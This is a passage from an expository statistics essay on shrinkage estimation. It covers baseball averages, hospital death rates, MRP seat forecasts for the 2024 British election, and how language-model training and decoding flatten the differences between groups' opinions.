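With a limit of one standard error, the minority's estimate could move only 10 points, from 30% to 40%, rather than to 42.5%. For a model with a fixed weight, a limit of D standard errors also keeps every group's mean squared error at or below (1 + D²)σ², however unusual the group is. When D is one, that is twice the mean squared error of the direct estimate. A group 40 points from the average would have a mean squared error just under 200 instead of 425.

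This protection adds little error if the model is right. With σ and τ both at 10 points, the limit affects only about one group in six and makes little difference for most of those. The average squared error rises from 50 to about 53, so the pollster keeps about 94% of the benefit of pooling.

Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, in their baseball data to see how shrinkage would treat an extreme case. Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season, but the James–Stein formula predicted only .290. When Efron and Morris limited the formula's adjustment to each average to 0.68 standard errors, the prediction was .351. In theory, this limit reduces the largest possible error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the sampling variance and keeps 80% of the formula's reduction in total error.

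The limit made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who started the season at .178 and then hit .316. The James–Stein prediction of .244 was already too low, and the limited one was lower still, at .218. Munson's early average was mostly bad luck, while Clemente's partly reflected real ability, but a rule based only on distance from the average can't distinguish the two cases. Over all 18 players, the total squared error was 5.01 without a limit, about 5.8 with the limit of 0.68 standard errors, and about 4.5 with a looser limit that gave Clemente .334. Eighteen players are too few to provide strong evidence about which limit is better in general.

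Information from outside the data distinguished Clemente from Munson. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional. If they had used those seasons to set a separate target for each player, they might not have needed a limit.

A statistician can get a similar effect by changing the distribution at the second level of the model. A normal distribution moves every estimate by the same proportion of its distance from the average, so the size of the movement has no upper limit. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026), which names the problem after Clemente, replaces the normal distribution with heavier-tailed ones. With a double exponential distribution, the movement levels off as the distance grows, much as it does under Efron and Morris's rule. With a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails,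 the movement eventually falls back toward zero, so the average has almost no effect on a group whose data conflict with it strongly enough.

Near the centre, both of these distributions shrink estimates slightly more than the normal one does. On the baseball data, Pericchi and Perez obtained lower total squared errors than James–Stein. Their 80% prediction intervals also included Clemente's later average, while the normal model's did not.

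*Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* proposes another version, which moves each estimate by at most a set distance λ. Groups within λ of the common centre get the central value, and all other estimates move toward it by λ. If λ were 10 points and the centre 55%, a group at 50% would move to 55% and a group at 30% to 40%. This protects outliers from large shifts, but it erases the small differences between groups near the centre.

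### When groups are not exchangeable

So far the outlier has been a single group that nobody could have identified in advance. Pooling can cause more systematic errors when information available before the poll distinguishes some groups from others, because the groups are then not exchangeable. The model may treat a whole class of groups as random draws around an average that doesn't describe them.

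In one common case, the groups form clusters. Suppose 45 of 50 groups have a true value of 58% and the other five have a true value of 28%. The average is 55%, and the standard deviation of the true values (τ) is 9 points. With a standard error of 10 points, each group's own data get about 45% of the weight. Pooling cuts the mean squared error from 100 to 23 for the 45 similar groups but raises it to 243 for the other five. Averaged over all 50 groups, the error falls to 45, so pooling looks very successful even though it more than doubles the error for every group in the smaller cluster.

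The true values affect the James–Stein error only through their overall distance from the target, so one central target works poorly if no group is near it. *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators* (2016) proposes estimators for such data that look for clusters and shrink toward several centres. In the example, this would nearly eliminate the error for groups assigned to the right cluster. But the assignment relies on the same noisy data. The midpoint between the clusters is 43%, which is 1.5 standard errors from either centre, so about one group in fifteen would fall on the wrong side and move toward the wrong centre.

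Groups may also differ on a characteristic the model omits. Kuriwaki and Yamauchi (2021), in *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas*, give two conditions for letting respondents in one place stand in for those in another. First, among people with the same recorded characteristics, where they live must not help predict their answers. Second, the other places must contain comparable people. If every Democrat lived in one district and every Republican in another, respondents in one district would be of little use for estimating opinion in the other.

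Standard MRP makes this condition harder to meet, because it can use only those individual characteristics for which population counts exist. Two districts may have the same age and education mix and still contain people with very different politics. Kuriwaki and Yamauchi's alternative gives more weight to respondents elsewhere who resemble those in the target district, including on traits that only the survey records, such as party identification. (The "synthetic" area in their title consists of real respondents.)

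One study used its method to estimate support for deporting immigrants in Florida's congressional districts. Estimates that used only age, gender and education made the districts look too similar. When race and party were added, the estimates varied in line with the districts' racial makeup. There were no true values to check these estimates against. In a separate test on voter turnout, where true values were available, the method was modestly more accurate than standard MRP and made similar errors. Adding predictors therefore helps, but unmeasured differences between places remain.

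A group's size may also be related to its true value. This is a particular problem for shrinkage because a small group's estimate depends mostly on the average. *The prediction accuracy of dynamic mixed-effects models in clustered data* points out that, unlike other omitted characteristics, size also determines how much data the model has to correct itself. If small groups tend to have higher values than large ones, the model puts the most weight on the average where the average is too low.

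Small groups may instead differ from the average in both directions, but by larger amounts than big groups do. The target is then right, but τ is too small for these groups. This may happen in polls, because Rennard and Xypolopoulos find that opinions become more distinctive as identities intersect, and each additional identity also leaves fewer respondents. If τ is 10 points for groups in general but 20 for the smallest ones, a model with a single τ of 10 gives a group of 25 respondents a weight of 50%, when the best weight is 80%. The average squared error for these groups is then 125, which is worse than both the 100 they would have with no pooling and the 80 they would have with the best weight.

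### The dispute over hospital death rates

These problems appear in a long-running argument over American hospitals. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, published each hospital's death rates on its Hospital Compare website. About 15% of heart attack patients who reached hospital alive died within 30 days. Some hospitals treated only a few such patients a year, so their raw rates were very unstable. Medicare adjusted for how ill the patients were and used a hierarchical model to shrink each hospital's rate toward the national average.

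This model's design almost guaranteed that small hospitals would be rated close to average. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) compared its results with the records of 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that it significantly underestimated death rates at small-volume hospitals. Adding each hospital's number of heart attack patients to the model improved its predictions. *Hospital Volume and 30-Day Mortality for Three Common Medical Conditions* (Ross, Normand, Wang and colleagues, 2010) reported lower death rates at higher-volume hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, after adjusting for patients' risk factors and hospital characteristics.

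The underestimate would be hard to detect at any one small hospital. Suppose the true death rate at small hospitals is 20%, the national average is 15%, and the model puts 10% of the weight on a small hospital's own record. The model's estimate would be about 15.5%, which is 4.5 points too low. At a hospital with ten patients, the standard error of the raw rate is nearly 13 points, large enough to hide that error. But 500 such hospitals have 5,000 patients between them, and the standard error of their combined rate is only about 0.6 points. Combining the hospitals averages out most of the noise in their individual rates but doesn't reduce the error from shrinking toward the wrong target.

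In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) concluded that Medicare was wrong to report small hospitals as having average risk, because its estimates for these hospitals, taken together, contradicted the data on them as a group. They also criticised the belief that shrinkage can do no harm, saying it holds only in certain stylised settings.

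George and colleagues analyzed 377,615 heart attack cases at 4,289 hospitals. They kept the hierarchical model but let the value each hospital's rate is shrunk toward depend on the hospital's volume. Estimated mortality clearly fell as volume rose. For the same patient, the estimate implies about 60% higher odds of death at a typical hospital with 10 heart attack patients over three years than at one with 1,000. They stress that this is an association, and that they did not try to establish whether low volume causes deaths.

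The researchers then let the between-hospital variance depend on volume too, and found that small hospitals differed more from each other than large ones did. A single target and a single τ were therefore both wrong for small hospitals. They had fitted the models to two years of data, and each change improved predictions for the following six months.

Medicare's administrators had meanwhile asked a committee of statisticians to assess the model. The committee's report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart attack patients can have an observed death rate of only 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. In 2006 the median hospital had 15 Medicare heart attack patients, and a quarter of hospitals had fewer than five. The committee wanted Medicare to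 keep small hospitals in the model, and considered it a top priority to evaluate shrinkage targets that depend on hospital characteristics, such as the number of beds.

The committee was more cautious about basing the target on the number of patients a hospital treats for the condition, for three reasons. First, a target based on volume would be unfair to small hospitals that perform well. If a small hospital's true rate is 15% but the target for small hospitals is 20%, a model that puts 10% of the weight on the hospital's own record will report about 19.5%. Second, poor quality may cause low volume, if patients and doctors avoid bad hospitals. Third, higher death rates at small hospitals may partly reflect differences in how sick their patients are that the data don't fully capture. Ash and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected volume as part of the target and called for more study, though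 they thought volume from earlier years was probably not a problem.

How much these objections matter depends on what the estimates are for. The committee saw its task as helping Medicare judge how each hospital performed with its own patients, compared with a national standard. But if small hospitals have higher death rates, that is useful to a patient choosing a hospital, whether the cause is a lack of practice or a bad reputation that drove other patients away. It is less useful if the cause is that small hospitals treat sicker patients, because going to one would not make this patient any sicker.

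Shrinking toward the average for small hospitals is unfair to good small hospitals, but shrinking toward the national average makes bad ones look better than they are. If small hospitals do worse on average, using the national average also makes the estimates for them less accurate as a group. Adding more hospital characteristics to the model would help to separate the good small hospitals from the rest. Ash and colleagues and George and colleagues both favoured shrinkage, but they disagreed about which hospitals should count as similar.

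### Conditions for and against pooling

Pooling has worked well when the groups are similar and their data are noisy. Morris reviewed applications that included income per person in small areas, false alarms at New York fire alarm boxes and law school admissions. In each case, shrunken estimates predicted new data more accurately than traditional ones. A test on new data is more convincing than Stein's theorem, because real groups rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

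Pooling should help a particular group if earlier surveys or knowledge of the group make it unlikely that its true value is farther than √(2τ² + σ²) from the target. The pollster's decision matters less when the group's sample is larger, because pooling then changes the estimate little.

Choosing a better target can change which groups gain. Suppose the minority's true value is 30%. Shrinking toward the overall average of 55% gives a mean squared error of 181, worse than the direct estimate's 100. Shrinking toward a regression prediction of 40%, with a remaining τ of 5 points, reduces the error to 68. Shrinkage now helps because the group is 10 points from its target instead of 25. A pollster should check whether the model is missing something that makes a group unusual before abandoning pooling for that group.

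Pooling is harder to justify when there is independent evidence that a group is exceptional but the model can't use it, or when small groups differ systematically from large ones and the model doesn't account for this. If the pollster only suspects that a few groups are extreme, a heavier-tailed distribution for the group values or a limit on how far each estimate can move will protect those groups, while making the estimates for the rest somewhat less accurate.

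The purpose of the estimates matters too. An agency that distributes money among thousands of districts may reasonably accept larger errors in a few of them if the total error is much smaller. A community organisation that wants to know what one minority thinks gains nothing from better estimates for other groups. How to weigh a worse estimate for that minority against better estimates for the others is partly an ethical question.

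## Why shrunken estimates understate differences between groups

People who use group estimates often want to know about the groups as a set, such as how much they differ or how many of them oppose a policy that most of the country supports. Shrunken estimates lie too close together to answer these questions accurately, even if the model is right and each estimate is the best available for its group.

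Suppose a survey covers 1,000 groups of 25 respondents, with an average of 55%. If the true values have a standard deviation (τ) of 10 points and the sampling error (σ) is also 10 points, the direct estimates have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or 14.1 points. Partial pooling halves each direct estimate's distance from the average, so the standard deviation falls to 7.1 points. In general, the direct estimates have a variance of τ² + σ², which equals τ²/w. Multiplying every distance by w multiplies the variance by w², so the shrunken estimates have a variance of wτ² and a standard deviation of √w·τ.

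The discrepancy is greatest at the extremes. About 46 of the 1,000 groups truly lie more than 20 points from the average. About 157 have direct estimates that far from the average, but only about 5 have shrunken estimates that far from it.

Shrunken estimates vary less than the true values because each estimate is an average of the values that a group might have. Among all the groups with an estimate of 42.5%, the true values vary around 42.5% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a few are near 30% and a few near 55%. The data can't distinguish these groups, so 42.5% is the most accurate estimate for each of them, but giving them all the same estimate leaves out their differences. Of the true variance of 100, the shrunken estimates capture 50, and the other 50 comes from how the true values vary around the estimates. The missing variance therefore equals the average squared error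 of the shrunken estimates, and it grows as the data get noisier.

Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen (2025) recount in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* that Arthur Eddington had supplied a formula for correcting noisy measurements of stars. In 1940 he complained that other astronomers were treating the distribution of the corrected values as an improved picture of the true distribution. He pointed out that it was as much too narrow as the distribution of the raw measurements was too wide. In the survey example, the raw values' standard deviation of 14.1 is 1.41 times the true 10, which is 1.41 times the shrunken estimates' 7.1.

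Whether shrunken estimates understate the difference between two groups depends on how one chooses the pair. If a pollster picks two groups because their shrunken estimates are 10 points apart, their true values will differ by 10 points on average. But if two groups truly differ by 20 points, their shrunken estimates will differ by only 10 on average. So when both samples are small, a small estimated gap between two religious groups is weak evidence that they agree.

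Shrinkage leaves the average across groups about right. But Frey and Cressie (2003), in *Some results on constrained Bayes estimators*, note that shrunken estimates typically give biased results for quantities that depend nonlinearly on the whole set of group values. The number of groups on one side of a cut-off is one such quantity. In the example, most members oppose the policy in about 309 of the 1,000 groups. The direct estimates give a count of 362, and the shrunken estimates give 240.

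Jaffe and colleagues give an example from a marketing experiment in which some customers received a promotional email and others did not. The shrunken estimates of the email's effect were positive for almost every type of customer, so a reader would conclude that it worked on nearly everyone. But a separate estimate of the distribution of true effects suggested that there was a second cluster of customer types whose effects were centred on zero, and that the email reduced website visits for some of them.

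When groups differ in size, shrinkage understates the differences among the small ones most. In *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, Gelman and Price (1999) studied maps that highlight the counties with the highest estimates. They used the sample sizes from a US radon survey, which ranged from 1 to 261 homes per county, and assumed that true radon levels were unrelated to sample size. If a map highlights a tenth of all counties, then by their formulas a county with one measured home has a 20% chance of being highlighted when the map uses direct estimates, but only a 2% chance when it uses shrunken ones. For a county with 261 measured homes, the chances are 7% and 13%. Much of West Virginia, where the survey measured few homes, would look quite uniform on a map of shrunken estimates even if its counties differed greatly. Similarly, if a pollster listed the most distinctive religious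 groups, a list based on direct estimates would be full of small groups, while one based on shrunken estimates would leave most of them out.

### Restoring the spread

The simplest remedy is to stretch the shrunken estimates away from their average until their standard deviation matches the estimated spread of the true values. Thomas Louis introduced this approach in 1984. Ghosh developed it in *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992) for subgroup analyses in which the researcher must also identify the groups above or below a cut-off. Statisticians call the results constrained Bayes estimates.

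If all groups have the same sampling variance, the constrained estimate weights the group's own data by √w instead of w. When w is one half, √w is about 0.71, so the small religious minority's estimate becomes 37.3%, between the shrunken 42.5% and the direct 30%. The average squared error across groups is 2τ²(1 − √w), or 58.6, compared with 50 for the shrunken estimates and 100 for the direct ones. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the constrained estimates never have more than twice the lowest possible average squared error, and never more than that of an unbiased estimate such as the direct one. Their error approaches twice the minimum only when the groups' own data provide almost no information.

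Stretching the shrunken estimates to get constrained estimates improves accuracy for groups more than about 12 points from the average, which is about one group in five. For a group 25 points from the average, it lowers the mean squared error from 181 to 104, but for a group exactly at the average, it raises the error from 25 to 50.

The constrained estimates have the right spread, but they don't necessarily put the right groups at the extremes. They rank equally sized groups in the same order as the direct estimates, and half of their variance is still sampling noise. They place about 46 of the 1,000 groups more than 20 points from the average, which is the correct number, but only about a third of those groups truly are that far from it.

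Unequal sample sizes cause a further problem, because the usual formula stretches all the estimates by the same factor. Suppose half of the groups have 25 respondents and half have 400, and the true values have a standard deviation of 10 points in both halves. After stretching, the estimates have the right spread overall, but the small groups still look too similar, with a standard deviation of about 8.3 points, and the large groups look too different, with one of about 11.4.

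Matching the standard deviation also doesn't guarantee the right shape. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, looked for a single set of estimates that would do well at estimating each group's value, ranking the groups and showing how their values are distributed. They estimate the distribution of true values by calculating, for every possible level of support, the probability that each group's true value lies below it, and averaging these probabilities across the groups. They then order the groups by expected rank and assign each one the corresponding percentile of this distribution. With ten groups, the lowest gets the 5th percentile, the next gets the 15th, and so on up to the 95th. If the estimated distribution were normal around 55% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the two lowest groups would get 38.6% and 44.6%.

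Ghidey, Lesaffre and Verbeke, in *A note on the evaluation of triple-goal estimates in linear mixed models*, compared triple-goal estimates with ordinary shrunken estimates in simulations based on the weights of 54 Ethiopian babies. The triple-goal estimates had about 5% more squared error for individual babies, but the shrunken estimates had over 23% more error in representing the distribution.

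These results depend on the model's assumption about the distribution of true values. Ghidey and colleagues also simulated true values that fell into two clusters, while the model assumed a single normal distribution. When the measurements were very noisy, the triple-goal estimates were closer to the true distribution than the shrunken ones, but both sets formed a single hump. An analyst therefore can't use triple-goal estimates to check whether the normal assumption holds. For this reason, *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2006) combines the method with more flexible distributions.

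A much larger simulation supports the same trade-off. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, compared the three kinds of estimate in 702 settings that imitated trials run at 25 to 100 sites, such as schools. The shrunken estimates had the lowest error for individual sites in all 702. The constrained estimates matched the distribution of effects across sites more closely than the shrunken ones in 694 settings, and the triple-goal estimates did so in 688. The improvement was largest where the data were noisy overall and some sites had much more precise estimates than others.

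An analyst can avoid the trade-off by reporting the full posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of true values given the data. To estimate how many groups lie more than 20 points from the average, the analyst adds up each group's probability of lying that far away, which gives about 46 in the example. The analyst can still use the shrunken estimate for each individual group, so those estimates lose no accuracy.

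Gelman and Price suggest drawing several complete sets of values at random from the posterior distribution and mapping each one. Every set has the right spread, and small counties are as likely as large ones to be among the highest. A county with a high estimate from many measurements will stand out on nearly every map, while a county with no data will stand out on about one in ten. Readers have to compare many maps, though, because a single map doesn't show which patterns the data strongly support, and a single draw is a poor estimate for any one group.

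The table compares the methods for groups of 25 respondents when σ and τ are both 10 points.

| Method | Estimate for the minority | Standard deviation across groups | Groups of 1,000 shown more than 20 points from the average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 14.1 points | 157 | 100 |
| Constrained | 37.3% | 10 points | 46 | 59 |
| Shrunken | 42.5% | 7.1 points | 5 | 50 |
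| One posterior draw | varies around 42.5% | 10 points | 46 | 100 |

### Seat forecasts in the 2024 British election

The spread of estimates matters in British general elections because the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins the seat. Suppose a party averages 24% across 632 constituencies and wins wherever it reaches 34%. If its vote shares follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, it wins about 100 seats. If a forecaster's estimates have the same average but a standard deviation of only 7 points, the forecaster will predict about 48.

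Several polling firms forecast the election of 4 July 2024 using MRP, which combines a partial-pooling model with census counts. They knew that MRP tends to make constituencies look too similar, a problem they call attenuation. Using the full posterior should remove the part of this attenuation that comes from ordinary shrinkage. Focaldata (2024), one of these firms, drew 500 sets of vote shares from its model and added up each party's probability of winning each seat. If the seat totals from such a method are still wrong because vote shares vary too little between constituencies, either the model shrinks the constituencies too much or the survey answers are too alike.

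Chris Hanretty, a political scientist who worked on the polling firm Survation's MRP model, found evidence of the second problem. In *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024), he fitted a simple model to successive waves of the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey. The model predicted people's voting intentions from how their constituency had voted at the previous election, with no separate constituency effects to shrink. In early 2014, more than a year before the next election, each extra point of past Liberal Democrat support in a constituency predicted only a third of a point more current support. Around elections, the figure rose much closer to a full point. Hanretty attributed this to voters learning during the campaign which parties can win locally.

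Some real flattening was also likely in 2024, because the governing Conservatives were about to lose roughly half their vote share. A party's share changes by the same number of points everywhere under a uniform national swing, and by the same percentage everywhere under a proportional swing. If a party falls from 40% to 20% nationally, a constituency where it had 60% drops to 40% under a uniform swing and to 30% under a proportional one. The proportional swing therefore halves the spread between constituencies, which a uniform swing leaves unchanged. Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) compared elections since the 1970s and found that swings tend to become more proportional as a party loses more of its vote. But in June 2024 Survation's model implied more flattening than a proportional swing would produce, with the Conservatives gaining votes in some of their weakest seats while losing about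 20 points nationally.

YouGov, another polling firm, adjusted its MRP estimates with an algorithm called "unwinding". According to YouGov (2024), the algorithm estimated from past general elections how each party's vote is typically distributed across constituencies, then refitted the model's constituency estimates to reflect that spread. This resembles a constrained estimate, except that the target comes from earlier elections instead of the current survey. YouGov called 92% of seats correctly and credited unwinding with helping it identify seats the Conservatives would hold, such as Huntingdon and Broxbourne.

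Survation made no such adjustment. On the eve of the election, in *Why wait for Survation?* (2024), Hanretty explained that the firm had kept its 2019 model because its seat totals had been reasonably accurate in 2017 and 2019. It predicted 470 seats for Labour and 68 for the Conservatives, who won 411 and 121. It predicted the correct winner in 83.8% of seats. The day after the vote, in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (2024), Hanretty reported clear attenuation. The model had generally overestimated parties where they were weak and underestimated them where they were strong.

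Hanretty nevertheless thought the main failure was in the national vote shares. Survation had put Labour at 40.7%, six points too high. To test this, he reweighted the respondents so that the national shares matched the actual result, then ran the model again. The attenuation disappeared for the three parties that won the most seats. It remained for the Greens and Reform UK, which Hanretty attributed to the difficulty of knowing where they were competitive. The new seat totals for Labour and the Conservatives were close to the actual totals.

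| Forecast | Labour's national share | Labour seats | Conservative seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, with unwinding | 39% | 431 | 102 |
| Focaldata, with unwinding | 40.0% | 444 | 108 |
| Focaldata, without unwinding | 40.0% | 476 | 68 |
| Survation, without unwinding | 40.7% | 470 | 68 |
| Survation, rerun with the true national shares | 34.7% | 406 | 113 |
| Result | 34.7% | 411 | 121 |

Hanretty concluded that unwinding "masks problems in the original composition of the sample". In this view, unwinding adds a second error that partly cancels the first, so a firm's seat total looks better than the data justify. Hanretty also compared the MRP model with a uniform national swing based on Survation's own national shares. The typical error in a party's constituency vote share (the root mean squared error) was 5.55 points for MRP and 7.61 for uniform swing. With the true national shares, the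 errors were 5.08 and 7.07. Since MRP did so much better, he saw no reason to think making its estimates more like a uniform swing would help.

An error in the sample can look like excessive shrinkage. Suppose half of the people who voted Conservative in 2019 remained loyal, but only 40% of those in the sample did. In a constituency where 60% had voted Conservative, the model would estimate 24% instead of 30%, 6 points too low. Where only 20% had voted Conservative, it would estimate 8% instead of 10%, only 2 points too low. In its later review, YouGov reported that its sample had the wrong balance of Conservative loyalists and defectors.

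A more extreme case comes from the United States, where uncorrected MRP estimates of the 2024 Republican vote were too low in almost every district, by a median of 19 points (*Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, 2026). The error grew by about 3.5 points for every 10-point increase in actual Republican support. Shrinkage toward the correct average could produce some of that increase, but it would make strongly Democratic districts look too Republican, so it can't explain estimates that are too low nearly everywhere.

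Unwinding may still be useful despite Hanretty's evidence. Even when Hanretty supplied the true national shares, which a pollster doesn't know before the election, the typical constituency error fell only from 5.55 to 5.08 points, so most of the error had other causes. The comparison with uniform swing is also weaker evidence against unwinding than it seems, because unwinding need not go as far as uniform swing. Focaldata designed its version to prevent swings that were more than proportional, and Hanretty later wrote that the Conservatives' losses had been proportional.

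Focaldata's two sets of figures provide the best comparison because they come from the same survey. Unwinding gave the Conservatives 40 more seats and Labour 32 fewer, which brought both totals closer to the result. It could have done so by correcting a real fault in the model or by offsetting Focaldata's overestimate of Labour's support, which was about five points. The difference between YouGov's 92% and Survation's 83.8% is weaker evidence because the firms also used different survey panels and models.

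Using past elections to set the spread is risky when an election has no close precedent. Focaldata warned before the 2024 UK general election that its adjustment might be too aggressive. Focaldata's *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) still held that many MRP models had been too flat, but called adjustments based on historical patterns "in some ways arbitrary". The firm has since replaced its adjustment with regradienting, which estimates the spread from the survey data. When Focaldata applied regradienting to the 2024 election, the results were more accurate than the original MRP output for five of the seven main parties.

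YouGov and Survation both did worse in constituencies with many ethnic minority voters. Hanretty found that Survation's errors tended to be larger where more residents belonged to ethnic minorities, and that most of its worst misses involved a strong independent candidate. In Blackburn, the typical error was 21 points. YouGov underestimated how much support Labour would lose in some of these constituencies. Its model had put all Asian voters in one category, and YouGov concluded in its review that it would probably have done better in some key seats by separating voters of Indian ethnicity from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi ethnicity.

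Widening the spread can't correct this kind of error, because it moves each constituency's estimate further from the average in the direction it already lies. If a model misses a collapse in Labour's support in one of its safest seats, widening the spread of Labour's vote would raise an estimate that is already too high.

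## How language models come to give averaged opinions

A hierarchical model calculates how far to move a group's estimate toward an average. A language model's answer about a group may also lie close to some average, but nobody calculates how close it should be. The actual distance depends on how companies build and use the model. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, post-training turns it into an assistant, and a decoding rule turns its probabilities into an answer. Each of these steps can merge the views of people who disagree.

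### Groups with little text

If many training documents connect a group with particular views, naming the group in a prompt changes the model's predictions a lot. If few documents do, the predictions mostly follow what is common in similar text. This resembles partial pooling, because groups with less data end up closer to the common pattern.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced this process in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears, then searched the training text for documents linking each food or garment to the culture. They found a strong link for only 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments. Many of the others were generic, such as T-shirts, or came from another culture, such as kimonos for Korea.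 The model produced more culture-specific items for cultures that appeared often in the training text, and none for some that appeared rarely. The borrowed items tended to come from the cultures that appeared often. This evidence about food and clothing is indirect, but a model could fill gaps in a group's opinions in the same way.

The amount of text that connects a group with a view therefore acts as the pooling weight. This amount has no fixed relation to sample size, because documents about a group are not a random sample of its members' opinions. Li and colleagues note that training text mentions some cultures more than others, regardless of how common those cultures are in the world. A thousand hostile articles by outsiders about a small religious minority could make the model's answers for that group more distinctive without making them more accurate.

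Pretraining captures how strongly a group's name predicts the words that follow, which is loosely similar to estimating τ². But it captures differences in what people write about groups, which may be much larger or smaller than the differences in how members would answer a survey.

The common pattern can also be an even split between the answer options instead of the population average. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier on 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The answers depended strongly on how the options were ordered and labelled, with a bias toward "A". Averaging over different orders brought the answers close to an equal split between the options, regardless of how Americans had answered. Such a model seems to best represent groups whose members are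 evenly divided. In the poll example, it would put the minority's support near 50% instead of the national 55%.

### One reward for people who disagree

Post-training usually begins with supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies. Preference training often follows. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and the developer fits a reward, a score for each reply that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is

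1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The reward depends on the prompt and the reply, but not on who made the choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when people disagree, rewards fitted to unlimited data rank replies by their Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

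This can produce a compromise that most people don't want. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red wins 7 of the pairwise comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement.

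The ranking also depends little on how much a reply matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, is a slight inconvenience to the majority but very valuable to the rest. If it is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%, its average value is 1.2. But replies that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so preference training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons alone.

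In the Borda count, a group's weight is its share of the comparisons. If minority members make 5% of the comparisons, their preferences get 5% of the weight, whether they make 50 or 500,000. With 500,000, a hierarchical model would estimate the group's value almost entirely from the group's own data. A single reward has no separate value for the group, so extra data only makes the average more precise. The group's weight also stays at 5% if groups disagree more, whereas a hierarchical model would pool less because τ² is larger.

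Even the choice of replies to compare can affect the ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the Borda result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two replies is better. Raising a third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of those two, even with unlimited data.

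A similar problem appeared with real opinions, in a Pew question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of four options first, although none of the three political groups ranked it highest. Averaging the groups' estimated rewards favoured the fourth option, "not at all likely". A modest change in the mix of alternatives also changed the Borda winner.

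A second number determines how far preference training moves the model. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, the probability of reply y is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is its original probability. Suppose the model originally gives one of two answers a probability of 60%, and 60% of raters prefer that answer. The two rewards then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training raises the answer's probability to 69% if β is 1, and to 99% if β is 0.1. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the change depends on both the raters' Borda scores and the original model. The developer typically uses one β for all prompts, so it can't reflect how much evidence exists about a particular group.

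These results apply most directly when a chatbot answers in its own voice. If a prompt asks how members of the minority would answer, the reward can depend on which group the prompt names. But raters outside the group can only judge whether the reply seems right to them, so the reward may reflect their stereotypes of the group instead of the group's actual opinions.

Some models' answers hardly depend on the person the prompt describes. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, asked three models for the views that people with different traits might hold on 16 questions from the World Values Survey. For half of the questions, the models generated views on only one side, whichever trait the prompt mentioned. For example, they described every group as favouring video surveillance in public places. *Readable, Faithful,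 Used* (2026) found that replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably toward the group's real answers. Yu and colleagues attribute the one-sided views to preference training, but they didn't compare models with and without it.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

Always taking a model's most likely answer, instead of sampling answers according to its probabilities, distorts the differences between groups even if the probabilities are perfect. If support is 60% in one group and 40% in another, the estimates become 100% and 0%, so a 20-point difference becomes 100 points. If support is 60% in one group and 70% in another, both estimates become 100%, and the difference disappears.

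Many systems let the user choose something in between by setting a temperature, T. For a question with two answers, the system divides the log-odds by T. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0 always gives the likeliest answer.

| Temperature | Group at 40% | Group at 60% | Group at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% | 97% |
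| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, both differences are too large, at 38 and 15 points. As the temperature falls further, the difference between the groups at 40% and 60% keeps growing, while the difference between those at 60% and 70% shrinks to zero.

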